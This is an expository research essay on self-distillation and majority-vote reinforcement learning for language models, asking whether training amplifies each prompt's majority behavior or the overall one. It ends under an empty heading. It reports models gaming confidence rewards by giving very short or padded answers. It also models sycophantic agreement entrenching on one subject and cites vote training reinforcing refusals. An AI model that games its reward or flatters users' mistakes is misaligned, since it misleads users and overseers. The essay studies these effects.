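# Which behaviors self-distillation amplifies: the majority within each prompt versus the majority overall

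## What it means to train a model on its own majority behavior

Self-distillation is the training of a language model on text, or on probabilities, that the same model produced. It is often described as making the model more certain of what it already tended to do, but what a model tends to do on one subject can differ from what it tends to do overall. Suppose a model agrees with users' mistakes in 4% of all its conversations. It almost never does so on most subjects, but it does so in 60% of conversations about the dosing of herbal remedies. (Both figures can hold as long as herbal remedies take up no more than a fifteenth of the conversations.) Agreeing with mistakes is then rare overall but usual on herbal remedies, so it is far from obvious whether training the model on its own answers should remove the habit, entrench it on that one subject, or leave both figures about where they were.

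### Contexts, traits and rates

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, treat a language model as a conditional distribution, a rule that takes a prompt x and returns a probability π(y | x) for every possible response y. These probabilities change with the prompt. The model builds its response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it.

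A *context* is whatever the model conditions on when it produces the next piece of text. For a whole answer, the context is the prompt. For a single token within an answer, it is the prompt plus the answer so far. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses this second definition for computer code. A 500-token answer has 500 token-level contexts, and the model may be nearly certain in some of them and evenly split in others.

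A *trait* is a property that an answer can have or lack, such as agreeing with the user or reasoning in Python. The *per-context rate*, p(x), is the probability that an answer to context x shows the trait. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt and counting how many show the trait. The *aggregate rate* is the average of p(x) over a set of contexts, which must be stated because the rate depends on it. In the example, 4% is the average over all conversations, and 60% is the average over questions about herbal remedies. Two very different models could produce that 60%. One model has a 60% chance of agreeing on every herbal remedy question, while the other always agrees on six questions out of ten and never on the other four. If training pushes each question toward its own majority, it will change the first model a lot and leave the second as it is.

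A trait is *locally favored* in a context when it is the most common outcome there, whatever its aggregate rate. For a yes-or-no trait, this means p(x) is above one half.

Most answers to a prompt can show a trait that the single most likely answer lacks. Suppose that on some question, agreement has 60% of the probability, spread over thousands of wordings, while disagreement has 40%, all of it on one stock sentence of correction. Agreement is then the majority trait, even though the stock correction is the most likely answer. Self-training methods differ in whether they favor the most common trait or the most common exact text, so a prediction about "the majority" is incomplete unless it specifies which is being counted.

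### Ways to train a model on its own output

The simplest recipe is to sample answers to a set of prompts and then fine-tune the model on them, which means raising the probability of each token in the sampled text. Done literally, this has no effect on average. Zhang and colleagues give the short proof. Each sampled token pushes its own probability up and, because probabilities must sum to one, pushes the others down. Likely tokens get this push often and unlikely ones seldom, in exact proportion to the probabilities they already have, and the expected pushes cancel:

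Σ p(v) ∇log p(v) = ∇ Σ p(v) = ∇1 = 0

Here the sum runs over all tokens v, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Sampling noise can still add up over many rounds, but it doesn't systematically favor any majority. The default for the invented model is therefore the third outcome, in which both figures stay the same apart from chance variation. Any systematic change requires a bias in the training process, and the methods in use differ mainly in where they introduce it.

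The sampling *temperature*, T, controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. The sampler raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If one token is four times as likely as another, a temperature of 0.5 makes it sixteen times as likely, and a temperature of 2 makes it only twice as likely. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

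*Truncation* removes unlikely tokens. Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. With a threshold of 0.9, top-p keeps only one token if that token has 95% of the probability, but keeps nine if ten tokens share the probability equally. The software that Zhang and colleagues use applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p, and the order matters because a high temperature makes top-p keep more tokens.

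Fine-tuning a model on its own samples, drawn at low temperature or with truncation, builds the effect of those settings into its parameters. Low temperature favors outputs that are already likely. But Zhang and colleagues typically pair truncation with a temperature above 1, which removes the unlikely tail and makes the probabilities of the remaining tokens more even. Self-distillation therefore doesn't always make a model more certain of its most likely outputs. In a closely related method, which Huang and colleagues analyze, the model generates several complete responses to each prompt and is fine-tuned on the one it assigns the highest probability.

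Reinforcement learning changes a model's behavior through a reward. For mathematics, the reward usually comes from checking each answer against a known solution. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead checks each answer against the model's own most frequent answer. The procedure samples a number of responses to one problem (64 in the main setup) and extracts the final answer from each. Responses that end in the most frequent answer receive a reward of 1, and all others receive 0. An update raises the probability of the rewarded responses, and the process repeats with new samples and a new count.

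This is the *majority-vote reward*. It counts only final answers, so two different derivations of the same number are two votes for that number. An answer can win with only 20% of the votes if the rest are scattered among other answers. The most frequent answer is rewarded whether or not it is correct. Zuo and colleagues mainly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each reward with the average for the same prompt, so a prompt on which all the samples agree contributes nothing to the update.

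A vote among samples is also only an estimate of what the model favors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. The model's real majority answer may be wrong, or a limited number of samples may pick a different winner than unlimited sampling would. Because of the second error, some updates will push against the majority in contexts where the model is closely divided. If the model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, for example, the less likely answer wins a vote of five samples nearly a third of the time.

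*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) groups the majority-vote reward with confidence rewards, which also come from the model alone but don't require a vote. Confidence rewards score a response by the probability the model gives it, or by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are on a few options. Reinforcement learning often adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the balance between reward and penalty determines how far the probabilities can shift.

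The remaining method gives one copy of the model more information than the other. In the version by Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, a student copy attempts a mathematics problem, and a teacher copy receives the same problem with a reference solution. The teacher writes nothing. It computes next-token probabilities at each point in the student's attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. This method is usually called on-policy self-distillation. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) explains that it is "on-policy" because the feedback applies to text the current student wrote, and "self-distillation" because student and teacher come from the same model. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists feedback on earlier attempts, instructions such as a request to be concise, and stand-in solutions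 chosen by majority vote as alternatives to a reference solution.

The phrase "its own majority behavior" fits this method least well, because the teacher is given a different context from the student. If a model writes long answers when given only the problem and short ones when also given the solution, training will push the student toward short answers, even on problems where most of its own answers were long.

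Still, self-distillation can favor what the student already does. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) analyzes the case in which the teacher is given one of the student's own correct answers as a demonstration. The teacher is more likely to be shown a common solution than a rare one, and it gives higher probability to attempts that resemble what it was shown, so the common solution becomes more likely relative to an equally correct rare one. If the demonstrations support both solutions equally on average, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change.

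### Sharpening

The term *sharpening* for this kind of drift comes from Huang and colleagues. They define it as any process that tilts a model toward responses with a higher self-reward, a score that measures the model's certainty without outside feedback. Their main example is the response's log-probability. With that score, sharpening moves probability toward the responses that are already most likely in a given context.

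Self-training cannot create information that the model lacks, so it is unclear why it would help. One proposed explanation is that a model's most likely response may be good but hard to find. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but searching all possible responses for the most likely one can be intractable. Self-training can help by doing that search in advance.

Formally, a model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on the response that the original model made most likely. With both tolerances at 5%, at least 95% of prompts must have at least 95% of their probability on the original favorite. The favorite is determined separately for each prompt, without averaging over prompts. The definition doesn't limit which prompts can be exceptions, so a model can count as sharpened even if it fails on every prompt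 about a rare subject. Herbal remedies account for at most 7% of the invented model's conversations, so with ε at 7% the model could count as sharpened even if every one of those conversations had moved away from the original favorite.

The definition concerns whole responses, which again raises the question of what to count. Huang and colleagues regard greedy decoding and low-temperature sampling as rough, token-level substitutes for sharpening, because picking the most likely token at each step can miss the most likely response. In the example of the stock correction, if the many agreeing answers share an opening word, greedy decoding could start with that word and never reach the correction, even though the correction is the most likely single response. Greedy decoding is certain to find the most likely response once that response holds more than half of the probability.

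### Two predictions

If self-distillation amplifies the majority within each prompt, each context in the invented model should move to its own majority. If every conversation about herbal remedies starts at 60% agreement with mistakes and every other conversation starts below 50%, agreement climbs toward 100% on herbal remedies and falls toward zero everywhere else. The overall rate ends up near the share of conversations about herbal remedies, which may be above or below the original 4%. He and colleagues derive this behavior for the majority-vote reward on a single prompt. The answer that won the first vote gains probability until almost no other answer is left, provided that it keeps winning and that each update raises its probability.

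The rival forecast is that all contexts move to the overall majority. The model corrects mistakes in 96% of its conversations, so training on its own answers would mostly train it to correct mistakes, and both figures would fall toward zero, including the one for herbal remedies. This forecast has some basis, because all prompts share one set of parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) object to the prompt-by-prompt account for this reason in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*.

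Some accounts of repeated self-training also consider tendencies of the model as a whole. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) argues that when each model in a chain learns from the previous one's output, the chain amplifies the biases the learners bring to the task. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) describe one output format crowding out the rest when reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. Neither account quite predicts that training will amplify the model's most common behavior overall, because a learner's bias need not match its most common behavior, and the format that takes over in *Echo Chamber* is not always the one that was most common at the start.

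A rise in a trait's aggregate rate does not show which of the two forecasts is right. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) explains why for training with a correctness reward. If training routes each problem to the strategy that suits it, a strategy that suits most problems will become more common overall, even though training has not favored it on every problem. The forecasts differ only in contexts whose own majority differs from the overall one, where a rare trait is locally favored or a common trait is locally in the minority. In all other contexts, which may be most of them, both predict the same change. A test therefore has to identify the contexts where the forecasts differ and measure the trait there before and after training.

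## The arithmetic of per-context and overall majorities

If training could adjust each context without affecting the others, we could calculate how far apart the two forecasts are. Training can't do this in real models, because every context uses the same parameters. But the assumption gives the prompt-by-prompt account in its purest form, and numbers calculated from it make real cases easier to judge.

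### Two rules for a yes-or-no trait

If a share p of the answers in a context show the trait, the *odds* of the trait are p / (1 − p). A rate of 60% gives odds of 1.5, and a rate of 45% gives odds of about 0.82. A yes-or-no trait is locally favored when its odds are above 1.

Suppose that a single token settles whether an answer shows the trait, and that the model has only two tokens to choose from. Sampling at temperature T then raises the odds to the same power as the probabilities:

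new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

If fine-tuning reproduces the sampled distribution exactly, these are also the odds of the new model. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds in every round. Over three rounds, odds of 1.5 become 2.25, 5.06 and 25.6, so a rate of 60% rises to 69%, 84% and 96%. A rate of 45% falls to 40%, 31% and 17%. The squaring compounds only because each round samples from the model that the previous round produced. Repeated training on samples from the original model would stop at 69% and 40%. Temperatures above 1 move rates toward 50%. At T = 2, for example, a rate of 60% falls to 55%.

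The majority-vote reward follows a different rule. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting distribution π₀ has an exact solution, which He and colleagues apply to the vote:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(s · r(x, y))

Here r is the reward and s is the strength. (He and colleagues write s as 1/β, where β is the weight of the penalty.) The majority-vote reward multiplies the probability of every matching answer by e^s before rescaling and leaves the others alone. For the winning side of a yes-or-no trait,

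new odds = e^s × old odds

A *full step* reaches this solution, but a real update goes only part of the way. The table compares three rounds at T = 0.5 with three full steps at s = 1, assuming the larger side wins every vote.

| Rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 45% | 40% | 31% | 17% |
| Majority-vote reward, s = 1 | 60% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
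| Majority-vote reward, s = 1 | 45% | 23% | 10% | 4% |

Both rules have their dividing line at one half, but a vote turns a slight preference into a strong one much faster than low temperature does. In log-odds, low temperature multiplies a context's distance from the line by 1/T, while the vote's reward adds a fixed amount s to it. At T = 0.5, a context at 51% reaches 52% after one round and 78% after five. One full step of the reward at s = 1 takes it to 74%.

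The two rules are closely related. With the log-probability reward of Huang and colleagues, the factor exp(s · r) equals π₀^s, so the solution is proportional to π₀^(1+s). This is the temperature rule with T = 1/(1 + s), applied to whole responses instead of single tokens. A strength of s = 1 therefore corresponds to a temperature of 0.5.

### How a winner takes everything

He et al. conclude that the answer that wins first on a prompt takes over, assuming a *stable majority* (that answer keeps winning) and *effective learning* (every update raises its probability). By their theorem, the answer's probability converges to 1, and the remaining distance eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round.

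The proof treats each real update as a fraction η of a full step. If p is the winner's current probability and ε = 1 − p is the distance still to go, one update gives

new ε = ε × [1 − η · (e^s − 1)p / (1 + (e^s − 1)p)]

The bracket always lies between 0 and 1, so ε falls every round. As p approaches 1, the bracket approaches 1 − η(1 − e^(−s)), which for full steps equals e^(−s), the rate in the theorem. With s = 1, full steps eventually close 63% of the remaining gap per round, and steps a tenth that size close about 6%. Progress is slower at first. A winner that starts with 10% of the samples closes about 15% of the gap in its first full step.

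Effective learning must mean slightly more than the theorem's wording suggests, because a probability can rise at every update and still level off, for instance by climbing from 60% to 65%, then 67.5%, and so on toward 70%. The proof rules this out by assuming that η never drops below some fixed minimum.

The stable majority is the more demanding assumption. He and colleagues defend it by arguing that, by the law of large numbers, a vote over enough samples finds the model's most probable answer, and that an answer whose probability keeps rising remains the most probable. Their training runs on single problems, described in the next section, test both assumptions.

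The theorem also implies that majority-vote training preserves the variety of ways the model reaches the winning answer. Responses with that answer all have the same reward, so their relative probabilities never change. If one derivation was twice as likely as another at the start, it is still twice as likely when the model gives only the winning answer.

### From single contexts to the aggregate rate

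Once every context has gone to 0% or 100%, averaging over contexts amounts to counting them:

aggregate rate at the start = average of p(x)

aggregate rate in the limit = share of contexts with p(x) > ½

Wang and colleagues arrive at nearly the same quantity from a single round of voting. The trait they study is a wrong final answer on questions with two possible answers. They show that the share of majority votes that come out wrong approaches the share of questions on which the model is more likely to answer wrongly than correctly. The two shares differ by at most exp(−2mγ²), where m is the number of samples per vote and γ is the minimum distance, across questions, between one half and the model's probability of answering wrongly. The share of wrong votes in the first round is therefore already roughly the overall error rate at which training will end, long before the model's own error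 rate reaches that level.

Three invented traits show how much the start and the limit can differ. The first is agreeing with users' mistakes, as in the earlier example, at a rate of 60% in the 5% of conversations about herbal remedies and 1% everywhere else. The second is using bulleted lists, at 45% in four-fifths of contexts and 95% in the rest. The third is ending an answer with a follow-up question, at 55% in four-fifths of contexts and 5% in the rest. The middle columns show the results of the temperature rule with T = 0.5. The final column shows the forecast if every context moves to the overall majority.

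| Invented trait | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit, each context to its own majority | Limit, all contexts to the overall majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with mistakes | 4.0% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 5% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 55% | 52% | 45% | 33% | 20% | 100% |
| Follow-up questions | 45% | 48% | 55% | 67% | 80% | 0% |

Bulleted lists are the majority behavior overall but become much less common, because they are narrowly in the minority in most contexts. The reverse is true of follow-up questions, which become more common despite being in the minority overall. Since the two forecasts are opposite for both traits, a test could distinguish them using only the aggregate rate.

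Agreement with mistakes is harder to catch because its overall rate rises only from 4% to 5%, which might pass for noise, while the rate on herbal remedies rises from 60% to 100%. After one round, the overall rate has fallen to 3.5%, so anyone tracking only that rate would conclude that the habit was fading. The overall rate falls at first because the 1% rates elsewhere drop almost to zero while the rate on herbal remedies has risen only to 69%.

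Training makes a trait more common overall if it adds the trait to more answers than it removes it from. It adds the trait in contexts where most answers already show it and removes it in contexts where most don't. In the case of agreement with mistakes, 40% of herbal remedy answers correct the user, and training changes these answers, which make up 2% of all conversations, to agreement. Training also removes the agreement that appears as a minority response in other contexts, in just under 1% of all conversations. Agreement therefore rises from about 4% to 5% overall.

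A trait's overall starting rate also limits its final rate. A context can end at 100% only if it starts above 50%, so a trait can at most double its overall rate. One that starts at 4% can't end above 8%, even if it reaches 100% in some contexts. For traits that start near 50%, the limits are too wide to be useful. A trait that starts at 55% overall can end anywhere between 10% and 100%.

Average accuracy can also hide questions on which a wrong answer leads. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) concerns voting at answer time, without training, but the same logic applies. If the correct answer leads on most questions in a test set, larger votes raise average accuracy, even though they make the wrong answer more likely to win on the questions where it leads.

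### Sampling with no tilt

Zhang and colleagues prove that plain self-training has no effect on average, and simple arithmetic gives the same result here. At a temperature of 1 and without truncation, the exponent in the temperature rule is 1, so the expected share of sampled answers with the trait is p. The three invented traits would keep their expected aggregate rates of 4%, 55% and 45% indefinitely.

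Individual contexts can still drift. Let p be the probability of the trait in a context. If each round refits the context exactly to n fresh samples, the expected value of p(1 − p), which measures how mixed the context is, shrinks by a fraction 1/n per round, or 1.6% with 64 samples. With a single sample, the context becomes certain immediately, so a context at 60% goes to 100% with probability 0.6 and to zero with probability 0.4. With more samples, every context still becomes certain in the long run, but this drift does not amplify majorities, because only six in ten of the contexts that started at 60% end up with the trait, whereas all of them would under true sharpening.

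*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for training by gradient steps. The expected probabilities stay constant to first order in the step size, while sampling noise lowers the expected entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. The second result requires a condition on the curvature of the entropy. It also holds when every sample has a reward of −1. Training then pushes down likely answers most often, so the loss of variety can't come from favoring the majority.

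Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured the size of these effects in practice. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated the process for five rounds. In the standard version, with a top-p threshold of 0.95 and two passes over each answer, the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% over four rounds, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats per token. With a single pass over untruncated samples, it stayed flat, at 0.292 and then 0.296. This second result comes from a single run, but it is consistent with the argument and suggests that sampling noise alone does little over a few rounds.

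Most of the sharpening in the standard version came from the second pass. The model trained on one sampled answer per question, and fitting that answer twice pulled the model toward it. If this were the only effect, the result would resemble the single-sample case above, where all the probability in each context moves to whichever answer was sampled.

Truncation explained the rest. It favors the majority, but only where the majority is already large. For a trait that depends on a choice between two tokens, a top-p threshold of 0.95 removes the less likely token once the other has 95%, and otherwise changes nothing. The trait would stay at 60% in herbal remedy conversations and drop from 1% to zero elsewhere. In the experiment by Sumit and colleagues, the share of token choices where truncation left only the most likely token rose from 73% at the start to 90% at the end, because the model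 became more certain and met the threshold more often.

### Votes that the smaller side wins

A vote has a dividing line at one half only if it finds the larger side. In a context where the trait has a rate of 45%, the chance that it wins more than half of 64 votes is a binomial sum, the formula that *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) uses for the chance that an answer reaches a given number of votes:

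Σ (from i = 33 to 64) C(64, i) · 0.45^i · 0.55^(64−i) ≈ 0.18

In a context split 45% to 55%, the smaller side wins outright about 18% of the time, and another 7% of votes are ties. With eight samples it wins 26% of the time, and with 1,024 less than 0.1%. The smaller side wins much less often in lopsided contexts. A trait at 25% wins only about 3% of votes, even with eight samples. He et al. consider eight samples enough for reasonable stability, but that is too optimistic for a context as close as 45% to 55%.

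The damage from a reversal depends on the size of the update. After one lucky vote, a full step at s = 1 raises the trait from 45% to 69%, making it the majority, and a 64-sample vote will almost never go against it again. An update that adds only 0.05 to the log-odds raises it to 46%, and reaching an even split would take about four more lucky votes than unlucky ones. Unlucky votes are much more common, so the real majority usually wins when updates are small.

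Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, turn this into a formula for questions with single-token answers. If two answers start close together, the runner-up's chance of eventually winning is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds a threshold proportional to the initial log-odds gap divided by the square root of the step size. In their simulations with ten options, two close leaders and votes of eight samples, the runner-up wins 30% of runs. By the formula, quartering the step size would cut this to about 15%.

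They also find that sampling noise settles the outcome early. In training runs continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions reached 95% on one answer, and no other answer later overtook it. He and colleagues' assumption of a stable majority is therefore a good description of training after the early steps, but it can fail during those steps in contexts where the leading answers are close.

The limiting formula therefore needs a small correction. The final aggregate rate is the average, over contexts, of the probability that the trait eventually wins, rather than the share of contexts above one half. For most contexts this probability is close to 0 or 1, so the correction has little effect. Bulleted lists are an exception because 80% of their contexts have a rate of 45%. If updates were so large that a single 64-sample vote decided each context, lists would win about 18% of those contexts by chance.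 Their final rate would then be around 34% instead of 20%, before counting ties.

### What the vote counts

The calculations so far assume two possible answers. With more than two, a trait can lose the vote even if most of the samples show it. Suppose 74% of the samples for a prompt show the trait but are split evenly among ten different answers, with 7.4% each, while the remaining 26% all give the same answer. The answer with 26% wins the vote, and training works against the trait. In the earlier example, agreement would lose to the stock correction in the same way.

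The condition p(x) > ½ in the limiting formula therefore applies only when there are two possible answers. In general, self-distillation amplifies the trait in a context if the most frequent answer there shows it.

Low temperature is similarly ambiguous because it can apply to whole answers or to one token at a time, and the second only approximates the first. According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), sharpening whole answers favors tokens that lead to a few likely continuations, while sharpening token by token gives relatively more weight to tokens that lead to many unlikely ones. In a small example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), squaring the probabilities of whole answers leaves 21.3% of the probability on answers that begin with a token whose continuations are uncertain, compared with 30.8% for a token-level temperature of 0.5.

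In the 74% example, the choice reverses the outcome. The next table shows the trait over three rounds under four procedures. The third row covers the case where the first token of an answer determines whether the answer shows the trait.

| Procedure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on exact answers, s = 1 | 74% | 51% | 28% | 12% |
| Vote on the trait itself, s = 1 | 74% | 89% | 95% | 98% |
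| Temperature 0.5, token by token | 74% | 89% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Squared probabilities of whole answers | 74% | 45% | 6% | under 1% |

All four procedures amplify a majority within the context, but two of them nearly eliminate a trait that most answers had. An experimenter who measured only the trait would mistake those two results for evidence against the prompt-by-prompt account, even though the vote or the squaring had favored the most common answer, as that account predicts.

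There is some evidence that this matters in practice. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) found in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that majority-vote training reinforced refusals more strongly than compliant replies. They attribute the difference to refusals ending in much the same words, so that the vote counts them together, while compliant replies vary.

The problem is worst for free text, where 64 answers may be 64 different strings and an exact-match vote has no real winner. *Semantic Voting* (2025) says majority voting works only for tasks where answers can match exactly, such as arithmetic and multiple choice, and groups answers by meaning instead. This requires deciding which differences in meaning count, and that decision can change the winner. According to *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal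 Calibration* (2026), putting answers into a standard form before counting can turn a vote that amplifies a bias into one that only reduces random variation.

Sometimes the majority vote is over something other than the trait. On a mathematics problem, the vote is over final answers, and reasoning in Python is only one way of reaching them. Since training preserves the proportions among responses that reach the winning answer, the trait ends at the rate it had among those responses. Suppose that 40% of all responses to a problem use Python and that half of all responses reach the winning answer. If 30% of the winning responses use Python and 50% of the others do, the rate falls from 40% to 30% and stays there. If the figures are 70% and 10%, it rises from 40% to 70%. Both changes depend on how the trait is correlated with the reward, not on whether the trait began above or below one half.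 When the reward can take more than two values, expressing this relationship requires a covariance.

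## Training on one mathematics problem at a time

The arithmetic assumed that training can adjust each context without affecting the others. Training on a single prompt comes close to this, because no other prompt contributes to the updates. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model without instruction tuning, separately on each of 25 problems. They drew the problems at random from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems with known answers.

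### Twenty-five separate runs

In each run, the model made 100 passes over its one problem and wrote eight solutions per pass. Each solution earned a confidence reward, the average log-probability of its tokens:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) · log π(y | x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the solution. The update favored solutions that scored above the average of the eight. The reward did not depend on correctness, which He and colleagues checked separately for the greedy answer and for the highest-reward solution of the eight.

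On 22 of the 25 problems, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident. On the other three, the greedy answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The table shows eight examples of these four patterns.

| Pattern | Problems | Greedy answer at the start | Highest-reward solution during training | Greedy answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
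| Success amplified | 262, 146, 258 | Correct | Correct throughout | Correct |
| Failure amplified | 222, 422 | Wrong | Almost always wrong | Wrong |
| Wrong to correct | 76, 131 | Wrong | Usually correct | Correct |
| Correct to wrong | 420 | Correct | Sometimes correct, sometimes wrong | Wrong |

This is largely what the prompt-by-prompt account predicts. Training on a problem that the model got wrong mostly made it more confident in a wrong answer. The estimate is rough, because with only 25 problems, 3 flips are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. The count of 22 may also be too high, because it records only whether the greedy answer was correct, so a switch from one wrong answer to another would count as no change.

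When the training set is a single prompt, the majority behavior within that prompt is also the majority over the whole training set, so these runs cannot show which one self-distillation would amplify if the two differed. They show how strongly it amplifies the majority within a prompt when there are no other prompts to favor a different behavior.

### Why three problems changed sides

Greedy decoding and the confidence reward can favor different answers, because greedy decoding chooses one token at a time and the reward ranks whole solutions. On problems 76 and 131, the greedy answer was wrong, but the solution with the highest reward was usually correct, and training moved the model toward it. The model's confidence rose on the three flipped problems as it did on the rest. The two corrections therefore came from sharpening toward an answer that already tended to get the highest reward,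 even though greedy decoding had not produced it.

Problem 420 fits this explanation less well, because a reward that keeps switching which answer it favors could have led to either outcome. The evidence is also partly after the fact, because He and colleagues recorded the highest-reward solutions during training, when earlier updates had already changed the model. A stronger test would be to predict each flip from the original model's solutions.

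One might expect the two measures to have disagreed more often, since the final answer barely affects an average over hundreds of tokens. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured this dilution in answers to science questions by a different model, Qwen2.5-7B. The answers averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the letter of the chosen option, and leaving that token out changed the average entropy by 0.0004 nats. A confidence reward averaged over a long solution must therefore depend mostly on how predictable the prose is.

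He and colleagues also tried the majority-vote reward, which ignores the prose, on four single problems to test the assumptions of their convergence theorem. On each problem, the same answer led throughout. It began with 7% to 15% of the samples, gained at each of the first ten steps, and held 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps. From step 20 onward, the gap to 100% shrank by roughly 8% to 12% per step, consistent with the constant factor in the theorem. However, these votes used 1,024 samples. The usual eight would have been a harder test on problems where two answers start close together.

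### Effects on problems outside training

In a second experiment, He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong. They again trained the model on one problem at a time, but this time they tracked its answers to problems 76 and 131, which were not in the training. In all six runs, the model's greedy answers to both problems went from wrong to right, even though training reinforced errors on the training problem.

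If training on one problem affected only that problem, the model would have kept its wrong answers to 76 and 131. The simplest explanation is that training on any problem might sharpen the model's answers in general because, as Wilson and colleagues emphasize, all problems share parameters. On each unseen problem, the model would then shift toward the answer it already gave most often. For 76 and 131 that answer was probably correct, since training directly on either problem had also made the model answer it correctly.

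Alternatively, the runs may have taught the model something useful on every problem, such as putting the answer in the expected format. If training mainly makes the model more decisive, it should also turn the answer to problem 420 from right to wrong and make the wrong answer to problem 222 more certain. If it teaches a useful skill, results on those problems should improve or stay the same. He et al. report results only for the two problems already known to improve, so both explanations remain possible.

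Other work makes it credible that the effects of training on one problem spread to others. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that ten steps of reducing a model's uncertainty on one unlabeled example improved performance more than reinforcement learning on thousands of examples. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded correct answers instead. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. They attribute much of the gain from some training examples to better formatting, but say that formatting does not explain the full gain from every example.

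One problem asks for a wind speed, and the supplied answer is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model gave 12.7 in 57.8% of its samples and 12.8 in 6.3%. Training rewarded only 12.8, and within 100 steps the model gave that answer almost every time. An outside reward can therefore overturn a clear majority within a prompt, whereas a majority vote would almost certainly have reinforced 12.7. Accuracy on other problems improved even though the model had learned the less accurate answer to this one.

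After about 1,400 steps of training on the same problem, the model's reasoning on it turned into unintelligible text in several languages, mixed with the correct calculation. Its solutions to test problems remained readable and accurate. The same updates thus helped with many problems, while the unintelligible text seems to have been limited to the training problem.

### Rising votes and falling accuracy

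When a model trains on thousands of problems, the effects that spread from one problem to another can become harmful. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority-vote reward on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, using batches of 64 problems and eight samples per problem. At first, accuracy on three competition benchmarks matched or exceeded that of a model trained with known answers. Accuracy then fell, while the vote reward kept rising because the samples agreed more and more.

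Changing the settings mostly changed when the collapse happened. The most stable combination delayed it to about step 1,000, roughly four passes over the data. Voting over more samples made it happen sooner. Runs with 32 samples per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the full first pass. A larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, but it also makes training push the model harder toward that answer.

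Even the early rise in agreement suggests that training on some problems affects others. During the first pass, which takes about 265 steps, the model trains on each problem only once. If training affected only the problems already used, agreement on each new batch would stay flat apart from chance, so any systematic rise must come from training on other problems.

The fall in accuracy is harder to explain by local sharpening alone. Local sharpening could make average accuracy rise and then dip, since some problems sharpen faster than others, but accuracy would eventually settle at the share of problems whose leading answer was right at the start. In runs with the base versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, the share of samples whose vote reward matched their true reward dropped to nearly zero, by about step 200 and step 40 respectively, so nearly all samples on nearly every problem agreed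 on a wrong answer. Those problems presumably included many on which the right answer would have won the vote at the start.

The behavior that spread from problem to problem need not have been the model's most common one at the start. The form of the failure depended on the reward. When He and colleagues rewarded the total probability of a response, the model began to give very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. When they rewarded the average log-probability, as in the 25 single-problem runs, it padded its answers with repetition. Both failures look more like ways of raising the reward than like the model's initially most common behavior spreading to every problem.

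With 600 steps in every run, the model avoided the collapse when trained on 32 or 128 problems but deteriorated on 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a small set produces local changes, while a large one shifts the model's behavior as a whole. As evidence, they report that the model moved about twice as far from its starting distribution with 512 problems as with 32. They measured this distance only on the training problems, so it doesn't show how far the model moved elsewhere.

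A further run used 32 problems on which a wrong answer had won a 64-sample vote with more than 40% of the samples. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when training repeatedly uses the same prompts. In this run, the errors became entrenched on the repeated problems, where the vote was wrong every time after 100 steps, but accuracy on two outside benchmarks improved.

### When the leading answer is right

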